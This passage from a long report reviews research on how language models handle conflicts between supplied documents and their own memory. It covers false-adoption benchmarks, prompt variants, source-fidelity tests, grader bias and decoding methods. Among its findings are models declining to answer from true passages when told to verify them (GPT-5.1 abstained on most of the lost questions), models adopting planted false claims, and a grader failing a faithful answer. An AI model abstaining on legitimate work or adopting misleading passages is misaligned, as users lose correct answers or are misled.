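| Model | Older events: Baseline | Older events: Verify | Recent events: Baseline | Recent events: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
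| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

On older events, Verify increased false adoption in all five models, and the increase was larger on questions they could answer without a passage. For o4-mini, false adoption rose by 60.4 percentage points on those questions and 41.1 on the rest. Given the false passage about Biden's nominee, o4-mini answered "Becerra" under Baseline and "Castro" under Verify.

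The wording of Verify suggests why. Its criteria are that the passage is relevant, contains enough evidence and doesn't contradict itself. A well-written false passage meets all three, as does a competently forged lease.

Verify also made the models less useful when the passage was true. On true passages about older events, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, and the other four models' accuracy fell by between 18 and 22 points. GPT-5.1 abstained on 536 of the 550 questions it no longer answered correctly. On 186 questions, it answered correctly with either passage under Baseline, but under Verify it accepted the false passage and declined to answer from the true one.

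Some of those abstentions may have been reasonable, because a passage can mention the right answer without clearly supporting it. Automated checks confirmed only that each true passage contained the answer. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the responses. GPT-5.1 gave the same grade for 92 percent of a balanced sample of 200, and no human settled the disagreements.

On questions about recent events, Verify reduced false adoption in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, hardly changed it in GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and raised it in o4-mini. Where false adoption fell, the models mostly abstained instead of answering correctly. Of the 247 false answers that Claude stopped giving, 243 became abstentions and four became correct answers. The models had little knowledge to check the passages against, since they answered only 1.3 to 10.0 percent of these questions correctly without a passage.

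### Checking and priority

Verify combines two instructions, to check the passage and to give it priority. To see which one caused the trouble, Lai and Huang tried other prompts on 902 of the recent questions. These are the results for o4-mini:

| Prompt | What it tells the model | False adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Passage-first | Prefer the passage in a conflict, with no check | 97.3% |
| Verify | Check the passage, but rely mainly on it | 95.6% |
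| Knowledge-Anchor | Answer from memory first, then compare, and keep the remembered answer in a conflict | 84.1% |
| Baseline | Use both, and give the answer you believe | 82.3% |
| Adversarial-Aware | The passage may be deliberately misleading, so trust your own knowledge in a conflict | 75.2% |
| Soft | Weigh the two, and prefer your own knowledge if the passage seems wrong | 69.0% |

All five models that received the Passage-first prompt showed the most false adoption under it, and all five showed less under Verify. Giving the passage priority therefore seems to increase false adoption, while checking it seems to help a little. The prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison can't measure either effect exactly.

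The prompt that favours memory, Adversarial-Aware, worked well on older events. It restored the right answer in 546 of the 552 cases in which Verify had switched GPT-5.1 from a correct answer to the false one. Compared with Baseline, it cut overall false adoption from 42.7 to about 22 percent in GPT-5.1 and from 33.9 to about 25 percent in o4-mini, while accuracy on true passages changed by less than a point in every model. It helped o4-mini less on recent events, as the table shows, because telling a model to trust its memory can't help much when it has no memory of the event. On those events it also lowered o4-mini's accuracy on true passages by 2.5 points.

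FutureBench counts the false passage's answer as an error under every prompt. That is fair for Baseline, which asks for the answer the model believes. But Passage-first tells the model to prefer the passage, so a model that answers "Castro" is following its instructions. Verify reduces this ambiguity by asking whether the passage is trustworthy, but doesn't remove it. ClashEval had the same problem.

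Every prompt also told the model to output only the final answer. A model that would otherwise have named Becerra as Biden's pick therefore could not reply that the passage was wrong to name Castro. To test whether room to explain would help, Lai and Huang returned to 31 recent questions that o4-mini had earlier answered correctly but then answered falsely under Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or the conflict. Because the model had already failed on these questions, 27 out of 31 is not a general error rate, but it shows that giving a model room to explain does not ensure that it will disclose a conflict.

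GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, was about a year old by December 2026.

### When the user and the document disagree

In many conversations the user also makes claims, which adds a third source. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Each question appeared in 13 versions: with no claim, with a right or wrong claim from a user or a document, or with claims from both in either order. The researchers controlled the wording of the claims so that the main difference was who made them.

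The researchers found that, on the common-sense questions, a correct claim from a user multiplied GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly by 7.9, and one from a document by 10.5. If the model would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of being right, a correct claim from a user would raise that chance to 89 percent, and one from a document to 91 percent.

Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training strengthened the preference for documents. On average, Llama models without post-training were influenced more by the user, while those with it were influenced more by the document. But when GPT-4o wrote more natural claims that fitted each question, the two sources had almost equal influence.

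Most of the models were bad at telling correct claims from wrong ones. When a model had the wrong answer, it accepted a correct claim from a user 87 percent of the time and from a document 90 percent of the time. When it had the right answer, it kept it despite a wrong claim from a user only 41 percent of the time, and despite one from a document only 31 percent of the time.

When the question is what happened, evidence law offers little support for preferring a source because it is labelled a document, as Holmes's opinion on marriage records illustrates. A tenant who saw the window already broken may be a better source than the landlord's letter. Reliability depends on how each source came to know the fact, and the one-line claims in this experiment did not include that information.

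When the question is what a document contains, a model should rely entirely on the document over the user. The experiment did not test this case, because none of its questions was about the wording of a text. It also used short claims instead of real documents, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### When documents contradict each other

A user may also supply several documents that disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) collects 5,781 examples and divides them into six types. Three types have a single right answer: those where some of the evidence is false, where the evidence supports conflicting chains of reasoning, and where it describes different dates. The other three call for a balanced summary, because the sources take different views, differ in their level of detail or describe different people with the same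 name.

The models did poorly where there was a right answer:

| Model | Some evidence is false | Conflicting reasoning | Different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 43.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6% | 44.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 42.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5% | 24.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-5 wrote some of the conflicting evidence, which may have affected its own score.

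One question asks whether activating a certain enzyme, for example with the drug metformin, reverses lung scarring in mice. One passage correctly reports that it does, and two false ones argue that it doesn't. A model that followed the majority would be wrong, and Sun and colleagues had found that when models answer wrongly, they tend to give the answer that appears most often.

Two documents can also conflict because they describe different times, and then both can be right. In one example, the question is which university a researcher attended in 2030. One text places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and the other, dated 2038, describes his 14 years at Macquarie University, so the answer is Macquarie. A lease and a later amendment may conflict in the same way. A model that finds "sixty" in one and "thirty" in the other should look at the dates before it doubts either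 document.

For the summaries, Yang and colleagues estimated each document's contribution to the model's answer. They gave a small separate model every combination of the documents and measured how much each document raised the probability of that answer. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised texts about different people with the same name, the first text accounted for 69.0 percent of the answer. With about three texts per question, an even split would have given it about a third. The other six models also favoured earlier evidence.

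The bias remained after the researchers shuffled the texts. Whichever text now came first accounted for 59.0 percent of Llama's answer and 55.2 percent of the answer from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. So a text's position matters, not just its quality. The method agreed with human raters only moderately, but about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activity. For most types of conflict, the classifiers could distinguish conflicting from consistent evidence well. The researchers conclude that models often detect conflicts that their answers don't reflect. This is plausible but not certain, because they made many of the consistent examples by removing documents, so the classifiers might partly have learned to recognise shorter inputs.

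The order of documents is a poor reason to believe one of them, because in a search system it usually reflects how well each document matched the query. Developers should therefore run important questions with the documents in more than one order and treat a changed answer as a warning.

### Reporting a document without believing it

The rest of the argument is inference from the law and these experiments. A model can be almost certain that a page reads "sixty days" and still doubt that the parties agreed to sixty. It can state both without weakening either: "This copy requires sixty days, but the page numbers jump from 3 to 5, so it may be incomplete." The libel plaintiff does the same when she quotes an article word for word and argues that it is false.

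A model that suspects a forgery and silently replaces "sixty" with "thirty" does not help the tenant. Its answer is wrong if the page is genuine, and even if the page is forged, she never learns that it differs from the usual form, which may be her best clue to the forgery.

When a document conflicts with what a model remembers, that is a reason to doubt the document, but how strong a reason depends on how often honest documents contain surprises. Suppose that, out of 1,000 leases based on a standard thirty-day form, the parties negotiated a different period in 50 and someone forged a different period in one. A lease with an unusual period then has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2 percent, of being the forgery. These figures are invented, but honest changes to contracts are surely much more common than forged ones. By contrast, accurate news articles all name the same person as Biden's pick to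 lead the health department. If an article names someone else and the model knows the event well, the article is probably wrong.

Draft Rule 901(c) requires the challenger to offer evidence of fakery before the proponent has to do anything more. A model could likewise be required to give a specific ground before it calls a document suspect, such as a reference to a clause that doesn't exist or a date that falls before the tenancy began. An unusual term by itself would justify only a short note that it is unusual. Without such a threshold, the model would attach warnings to every negotiated lease, and users would learn to ignore them.

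### When the user wants one answer

This approach is easy to follow when the model can write two sentences, but harder when the user asks for one word or number, as in FutureBench.

The question often determines which answer to give. If the user supplies the false article and asks, "According to this article, whom did Biden pick? Just the name", the answer is "Castro". If the user supplies the same article but asks, "Whom did Biden pick? Just the name", the answer is "Becerra", even though the model's beliefs haven't changed. A user who pastes a lease and asks for the notice period is asking what is in the document, so "sixty" is a complete answer even if the model finds the term surprising.

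A one-word answer can be accurate but dangerous. Suppose a leaflet misprints a drug's maximum daily dose as 300 mg instead of 30 mg, and a user pastes it in and asks for the maximum it gives, as a number only. The model should break the requested format and put a warning before the number, because the user may stop reading once they have it. It could write, "Do not take this without checking: the leaflet gives 300 mg, ten times the usual maximum," which still reports the leaflet faithfully.

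At other times the user needs a decision, and one answer is safe whichever document is right. A tenant who wants to leave on June 30 has a lease that requires sixty days' notice and an email from the landlord that mentions thirty. She asks for the last day she can give notice. The model can't tell which document governs, but notice by May 1 satisfies both. It should give her that date and briefly explain why it chose the earlier deadline.

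Doubts about a document are difficult to report when a program accepts only one value. A property company might have a model read 3,000 leases and fill in a single column headed "Notice period". If the model enters "60" for the lease with the suspect page, the company won't see the doubt, and if it leaves the cell blank, the company won't see what the page says. No instruction to the model can fix this, because the table has no place for the second piece of information. The developer has to add a column for doubts, and someone at the company has to read it.

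## Testing whether a model keeps to its sources

FACTS Grounding, from Google, and FaithEval, from Salesforce, both test whether models keep to a supplied source. But a model can pass FACTS Grounding with facts it learned in training, and it can get full marks on part of FaithEval by repeating false statements from the source, so developers need to know what each score measures.

### FACTS Grounding

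In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 tasks. According to *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways*, 860 are public, and the company keeps the other 859 private so that developers can't tune their models to them. People wrote the tasks, and each combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one legal task, the document covers how courts have applied a limit on federal marijuana prosecutions, and the user asks what the First Circuit concluded.

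Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version in December 2025, with the same tasks but new graders. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, now grade every answer (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). Researchers usually call such models "judges". An answer passes only if the supplied text supports every claim that needs support. The graders also fail answers that dodge the request, such as replying that a company "faced challenges" when asked why its revenue fell.

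The same paper reports how well each model answered factual questions from memory:

| Model | FACTS Grounding | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 percent, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. All of these models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

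Newer models did not always keep to their sources better, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade will help. Gemini 3 Pro remembered far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept to its documents less well, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on documents than Opus 4.1, while its memory score hardly changed.

The graders make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, about 79 percent of which the human raters had passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans 75.9 percent of the time and GPT-5 71.6 percent, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed more often. Such a grader would be useless, of course, because it would never catch an unsupported claim. The published rates imply the following counts:

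| Grader | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | Supported answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

If these error rates held across the whole benchmark, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 78 percent, barely above GPT-5.2's score. The rates can't hold exactly for every model, because they also imply that a model that never gave a supported answer would score about 42 percent, and o3 scored less than that, perhaps partly because the graders also fail evasive answers. Still, a gap of a few points near the top may reflect grading errors rather than differences between the models.

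Cheng and colleagues used graders from two companies, Google and OpenAI, because models tend to favour their own output. Models from these companies got the four highest scores. But OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini got the two lowest scores of the 15 models, so favouritism can't explain the whole ranking.

### FaithEval

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, tested 18 models on about 4,900 questions, each with a flawed passage. The prompt told the models to use only the passage. There were three kinds of flaw:

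- **Unanswerable:** The passage lacks the answer. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015. The correct response is "unknown".
- **Inconsistent:** Two passages give different answers, such as different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The correct response is "conflict".
- **Counterfactual:** The passage contradicts well-known science, for example by claiming that wood is magnetic. The correct response is the passage's false answer.

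The scores are out of date, since the newest models tested are from September 2024. GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the science questions correctly with no passage. With a counterfactual passage, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5 percent of the time, though people could find that answer in 95 percent of a sample. The remaining 52.5 percent includes questions GPT-4o didn't know and wrong answers that came from neither the passage nor its own knowledge, so it is not quite the rate at which the model overrode the passage with what it already knew.

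Many models also did poorly at indicating that a passage lacked the answer. Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, scored 75.8 percent on the original passages and 7.4 percent on the unanswerable ones. Some models did much better when passages conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-4 series averaged about 89 percent on that task.

The prompts made both of those tasks easier than they would be in ordinary use, because they indicated which flaw to look for. On unanswerable passages, an extra sentence told the model to reply "unknown" if the information was missing, and on inconsistent ones a similar sentence told it to reply "conflict". But when Ming and colleagues added the conflict sentence to questions with sound passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score fell from 90 to 85 percent and GPT-4o's from 85 to 83 percent.

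*aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and scores a model higher for keeping to the passage "even when that context is flawed". This is reasonable when the question is what the passage says. But someone reading a safety report might take a high score to mean that the model is hard to mislead, when a model that accepted every false claim in the passage would score highest on the counterfactual questions.

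### What the two tests capture

This comparison with evidence law is an inference, since neither group of researchers set out to test legal distinctions.

| Legal distinction | FACTS Grounding | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| A document's contents or someone's memory of them | Partly. A supported claim may still have come from memory | Yes, when the passage is counterfactual |
| What a document says or what is true | No. Every task is about the document | No. Every question is about the passage |
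| A document that lacks the answer | Not tested separately | Yes |
| A document that never arrived | No | No |
| Documents that disagree | Not tested separately | Yes, but "conflict" doesn't identify which document says what |
| Exact words or a paraphrase | No | No |
| A full account or an evasive one | Yes | No |

FACTS Grounding also can't measure whether a model marks what comes from outside the document, which is half of source fidelity. Suppose a model correctly reports a lease's sixty-day notice period and adds, "This isn't in your lease, but local law may set a different period." The addition would help many tenants, and a lawyer would see that it keeps the two sources separate. But because the task tells the model to use only the document, FACTS Grounding would count the addition as an unsupported claim and could fail the whole answer.

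The most serious gap is that neither test measures whether a model can state what is true after being given a false document. *FutureBench* does measure this, but not whether the model can report what the document says. Separate benchmarks use different passages and questions, so a developer who combined their results would find it hard to tell whether a model can distinguish the two tasks.

### A test based on the rule

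The following proposed test has no results yet. It borrows the legal distinction between proving what a document says and proving that it is true, and includes a question of each kind about the same document.

Suppose the test question asks for the capital of Poland. The tester first asks it in several wordings, without supplying a document, and records the closed-book answers. If the model answers "Warsaw" every time, the tester counts the fact as learned. When the model later contradicts a supplied document, the tester needs this record to tell whether the model overrode the document with a learned answer or misread it.

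The tester then prepares four versions of a guidebook page. One names Warsaw as the capital, one names Kraków, and one describes Poland without naming a capital. In the fourth version, the message mentions an attached guidebook but includes no file. The model answers two questions about each version:

| Guidebook page | "Which city does this guidebook name as the capital?" | "Which city is the capital of Poland?" |
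|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Contradicts memory | Kraków | Warsaw, with a note that the guidebook differs |
| Lacks the answer | It doesn't name one | Warsaw, from general knowledge |
| Is absent | No guidebook arrived | Warsaw, from general knowledge |

The agreeing page is a control. If a model can't find "Warsaw" there, its errors on the Kraków page may come from misreading the page rather than overriding it. Each question needs a new conversation, because Jeripity Venkata found that models follow a document less after they have stated their own answer. The instructions also have to be identical for all four versions so that they don't hint at which flaw to expect, as the instructions in FaithEval did.

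The model returns three things, which the tester scores separately:

1. **The answer.** A program compares it with the expected answer.
2. **The quotation.** A program checks that the quoted sentence appears in the file, and that it contains the fact the answer depends on.
3. **The stated source.** The model has to state whether its answer came from the guidebook, general knowledge or both.

Separate scores distinguish errors that affect users differently. Suppose a guidebook page names Kraków, the user asks what the guidebook says, and the model answers "Warsaw". If the model attributes this to general knowledge, the user can see that it answered the wrong question, but if it credits the guidebook, the user has no warning. Both answers override the guidebook, but the second also misstates the source, like a witness who claims to have read a document she never saw.

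Naming a source doesn't prove that the model's answer came from it. When the guidebook agrees with the model's memory, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. The page that contradicts the model's memory is more informative, because a model that answers "Kraków" almost certainly took that answer from the page.

The test should also include both short and long documents, because a model that can read a passage may still fail to find it in a long document. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* reports that in CiteVQA, a study of cited evidence, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B scored more than 13 points higher when researchers gave it only the relevant pages. A developer whose model has this problem should improve the search before retraining the model to trust its documents.

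### Two error rates

Let $N$ be the number of items the model knows closed-book. On the pages that contradict its memory,

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{O}{N} \qquad \text{false adoption rate} = \frac{A}{N}$$

where $O$ is the number of overrides when the tester asks what the document says, and $A$ is the number of false adoptions when the tester asks what is true.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model knows 200 of 300 items closed-book. The tester gives it a contradicting page for each of the 200 and asks both questions:

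| Answer | Asked what the document says | Asked what is true |
|---|---|---|
| The document's claim | 160 | 120 |
| The remembered fact | 30 | 70 |
| Something else | 10 | 10 |

The override rate is 30/200, or 15 percent. The false adoption rate is 120/200, or 60 percent. This model usually reports documents accurately, but more often than not it also adopts false claims from them.

A single fidelity score would hide that. Suppose a model always follows the text, whatever the question. Its override rate is 0 percent and its false adoption rate is 100 percent. A test that asked only what the document says would give it a perfect score. Averaging the two kinds of question doesn't help much, because the model would get 50 percent, and so would a model that always answers from memory and has the opposite fault:

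| Invented model | Override rate | False adoption rate | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 15% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Always follows the text | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers from memory | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Refuses every question | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers every question correctly | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tester has to report how often the model answers correctly as well as the two error rates, because a model that refuses every question makes neither error.

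Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio leaves out the "something else" row, so it would be 30/190, or 15.8 percent, for the contents questions. Dividing by all $N$ items includes that row. The two results differ little here, but the difference grows when a model often gives a third answer.

With only 200 items, chance also affects the measured rates. With the usual 95 percent margin of error, the override rate is between about 10 and 20 percent and the false adoption rate is between about 53 and 67 percent, so a second model with an override rate of 13 percent would not be clearly better.

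Comparing models is also difficult because they can answer different items from memory. A larger model may be able to answer 280 of the 300 items, including obscure ones it recalls less reliably, while another can answer only 200. Their rates would then cover material of different difficulty. The tester should therefore report two sets of rates for each model, one for all the items it can answer from memory and one for the items that every model can.

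### Graders with their own memories

A model used as a grader can also rely on what it learned in training instead of the material it is given, which is the problem the test is meant to measure. Sun and colleagues found this in *Task Matters*, the experiment that kept the facts the same and changed the task. One of their source datasets, WikiContradict, used a language model to compare free-text answers with a reference answer. They repeated this on 50 examples with GPT-4o as the grader and had people mark the same answers.

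In one example, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The passage said yes and gave absurd advice, such as polishing away the decay with sandpaper and applying motor oil. The tested model repeated the passage, as its instructions required. GPT-4o graded the response against the reference answer, "Yes". It stated that the two agreed but marked the response incorrect because the treatments were dangerous.

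Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two graders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human graders, and 0.90 among the human graders.

The gap between the two kappas amounts to only about three answers in a set of 50 if each grader passed half of the answers. Chance agreement would then be 50 percent, and the kappas would correspond to agreement on 89.5 and 95 percent of answers. Another possible explanation for the toothache example is that GPT-4o's safety training made it reluctant to approve harmful advice. The experiment shows that a grader can mark a faithful answer wrong, but it is too small to show how often.

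Sun and colleagues suggest that newer models may be worse graders, because GPT-5.2 had so much trouble disregarding plausible passages. They didn't test GPT-5.2 as a grader, so this is a conjecture.

Even a small bias matters for the proposed test, because it affects the contradicting pages most. A grader that relies on its training instead of the page may fail a model for correctly reporting that the guidebook names Kraków, and pass one that answers "Warsaw". The first mistake lowers a faithful model's score, and the second hides a case where the model overrode its source. If the grader and the tested model come from the same company, they may share factual errors, and the grader would miss mistakes that a person would catch.

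Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice format avoids the problem, as does the list of acceptable sentences they used for the copying task. Several safeguards follow from their experience and from the other benchmarks:

- **Match short answers exactly.** A program has no beliefs about Poland. It does need a list of acceptable forms, such as "60 days" and "sixty days". In FaithEval, accepting more ways of saying "unknown" changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than one point.
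- **Keep the answer separate from the explanation.** FaithEval counts a response as correct if it mentions the expected answer, so "sixty, not the usual thirty" might match either number. A separate answer field containing only "sixty" avoids this.
- **Test the grader's memory.** If long answers make a model grader necessary, the tester can ask it the same closed-book questions. People should then check every item on which the grader's memory contradicts the expected answer.
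- **Report the grader's accuracy by type of page.** A grader might agree with people on 98 percent of agreeing pages and 80 percent of contradicting ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall figure of 89 percent hides the problem.

Telling the grader to ignore its own knowledge is a weaker safeguard. GPT-4o failed to follow its grading instructions in the toothache example.

### Invented and natural conflicts

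An invented conflict is easy to control because the tester can choose a fact the model gets right without the document, decide how far the false claim is from the truth, and put the claim anywhere in the document. But an edited page may contain clues that no genuine document would have, such as a Washington Monument in London, so the tester has to change every related detail and have a person read the result.

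Real passages lack such clues. Kortukov and colleagues found few overrides with them, which suggests that tests with invented passages may exaggerate the problem. Natural conflicts were also common, because the models answered so many questions wrong without a passage. Llama2-7B's closed-book answer conflicted with the passage on 54 percent of Natural Questions items and 82 percent of NewsQA items.

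However, many of those wrong answers may have been guesses. If a model only guessed malaria when asked which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, a passage giving the answer as cholera should easily change its response. A well-learned fact could be harder to displace. Because every passage was true, the experiment also could not measure how often models adopt false claims from a passage.

Amended laws would test a harder kind of natural conflict, in which the model learned something thoroughly and it later stopped being true. Until December 1, 2023, Rule 106 did not cover unrecorded spoken statements, and now it does. A tester could supply either version of the rule, with its date:

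- With the current text, a model that reports that the rule excludes spoken statements is answering from an outdated memory.
- With the old text, a model that presents the exclusion as current law has adopted a claim that is now false, from a document that was accurate when someone wrote it.

The formulas work unchanged when the tester supplies the old text, provided that the model states the current law correctly closed-book. They do not work when the tester supplies the current text to a model whose closed-book answer is outdated, because $N$ includes only items that the model answers correctly closed-book. The tester would need a separate override rate for items on which the model consistently gives the old answer.

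Natural conflicts also stop working once models learn the new rule. Most models released in 2026 have probably learned the 2023 amendment, so the tester has to keep finding newer conflicts. The closed-book question shows which items still work for each model. The answer key also needs a date, because the amendment changed the correct answer to "Does Rule 106 cover spoken statements?"

For contracts, a tester could look for natural conflicts in the agreements that companies file with the US securities regulator. Some must contain unusual notice periods or interest conventions that the parties negotiated. The tester would ask the model for the usual term, then supply a contract that departs from it and ask what the contract requires. This would measure overrides in the same situation as the altered lease, but with unaltered contracts. It would not measure false adoption, because an unusual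 term in a genuine contract isn't false.

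## Training and instructing models to keep to their sources

Developers can influence how a model uses a supplied document when they train it, when they write its instructions, and while it generates an answer. Most methods they have tried push the model towards the document or towards its own memory, regardless of what the user has asked.

### How a model learns to read and to recall

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on text they had written. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university and a subject of study, and wrote several differently worded biographies of each. They then tested whether a model could recall these facts without a document, whether it could answer from a biography of someone new, and which answer it gave when a biography contradicted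 what it had learned.

When each training document described a person only once, the models learned to recall facts from training but not to use facts given in a document, because nothing earlier in the document could help them predict the next fact. When documents described each person twice in different words, the models learned both skills. But when a document contradicted a fact from training, these models consistently followed the document, even if they had learned the fact well.

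Real text contains mistakes, so the researchers next changed some facts in the first of the two descriptions. Changing 1 percent of them was enough to make the models rely on memory over the supplied text by the end of training. The models also became worse at reading. They correctly answered only 31.5 percent of questions about new people, even when given the right biography.

The researchers fixed most of this by making some people far more common than others, with the most common person appearing 100 times as often as the hundredth. Rare people appeared too seldom for the models to memorize them well, so the models had to keep relying on the document, and their accuracy on new people rose to 84.0 percent. They now used memory for common people and the document for rare ones. With the same imbalance but no mistakes, the models mostly followed the document for everyone.

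To use both sources in a balanced way, models therefore needed training data with repetition, a few contradictions, and a mix of well-known and obscure subjects. Developers often try to remove these features, but Kim and colleagues warn that too much cleaning might do harm.

But "balanced" here means the model relies on its memory for well-known facts. Although this is sensible when answering questions about the world, it is a bad way to report what a document says.

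Post-training can make a model rely more on a supplied document and less on what it remembers. Before instruction tuning, when the two conflicted, Pythia-6.9B gave the remembered answer 86.8 percent of the time and the document's answer 5.3 percent of the time. After training on Tulu, a public collection of instructions and responses, it gave the remembered answer 18.3 percent of the time and the document's answer 77.7 percent. OLMo-7B also shifted toward the document, but Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent effect of post-training across model families.

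Kim and colleagues could also shift the balance in their small models by changing the error rate in the later training data. They suggest including more errors for models that search the open web and fewer for models that work with curated legal or medical databases. But this would give a model the same level of trust for every question. A lawyer using such a database may want to know both what a 1990 judgment held and whether it is still good law, and the model would need to treat the same page differently for each question.

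### Comparing answers with and without the document

Other methods change how the program picks each token, without changing the model's weights. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, context-aware decoding. The program runs the model twice at every step, once with the document and once without, and favours the tokens that the document makes more likely.

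A model gives each candidate token $y$ a score $z$. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. Context-aware decoding uses

$$p(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{doc}}(y) - \alpha\,z_{\text{none}}(y)\big]$$

where $z_{\text{doc}}$ is the score with the document, $z_{\text{none}}$ is the score without it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

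Take the lease that requires sixty days' notice, with invented scores and $\alpha = 1$:

| Candidate | Score with the lease | Score without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thirty" | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2 × 3.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 |
| "sixty" | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 |

Ordinary decoding gives "sixty" a probability of 38 percent, so the model would probably override the lease. The adjustment raises it to 88 percent.

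The method can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a different lease requires thirty days' notice but gives the landlord sixty days to return the deposit. With this lease in the input, "thirty" might score 5.0 and "sixty" 4.0, so the model would probably answer correctly. The scores without the lease are still 4.0 and 1.0, so the adjusted scores are 6.0 for "thirty" and 7.0 for "sixty". The model is now more likely to give the wrong number, because the deposit clause raised the score of "sixty" by more than the notice clause raised the score of "thirty".

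Experiments show both effects. Shi and colleagues raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, from 9.6 to 37.7 percent on questions with swapped names. But *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy from 88.6 to 55.8 percent on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. Across six open models, accuracy rose by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the model's memory and fell by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. The studies used different models, questions and settings, so the usual size of the loss is uncertain.

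Zhou and colleagues reduce the damage by adjusting the scores only when their program predicts a conflict. The program bases this prediction on how much of the model's attention goes to the document and how much to its own output. With this change, Llama3-8B scored 88.0 percent on TriviaQA. On swapped names it scored 65.3 percent, compared with 56.0 percent using the original method.

Lee and colleagues noticed that the usual comparison removes both the passage and the instruction to use it. They therefore made two separate comparisons, one with an unrelated passage and one with an instruction to ignore the passage and use the model's own knowledge. Changing the passage had a far larger effect on the scores, but the effect of the instruction was more concentrated in cases of conflict. Weighting the instruction comparison twice as heavily as the passage comparison produced a gain of 7.2 points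 on contradictory passages and 0.8 points on ordinary ones. The method requires a third run of the model at every step.

This result appears to fit the legal comparison well. A stronger instruction gives more weight to the user's choice of source, and that choice should decide whether the model relies on the text or its memory. The same technique might help a model answer from memory when the user asks what is true, but the passage experiments tested only instructions to use the passage.

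Many developers can't use these methods, which require the score of every candidate token. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, could not run them on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI did not reveal those scores. They did test how unhelpful passages affected GPT-5.2 and four other models, and all five gave up some correct answers. For example, an open model correctly answered that the United States normalized relations with China on January 1, 1979, but changed its answer to 1978 after reading a passage that mentioned an announcement in that year.

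Their own method falls back on the model's closed-book choice of token when the document hardly changes the model's predictions and the model is confident without it. This preserves the correct date. But if the user asks what date the passage gives for normalization, the right answer is that the passage doesn't give one, and answering with the closed-book date would override the passage.

### Adjustable reliance on memory

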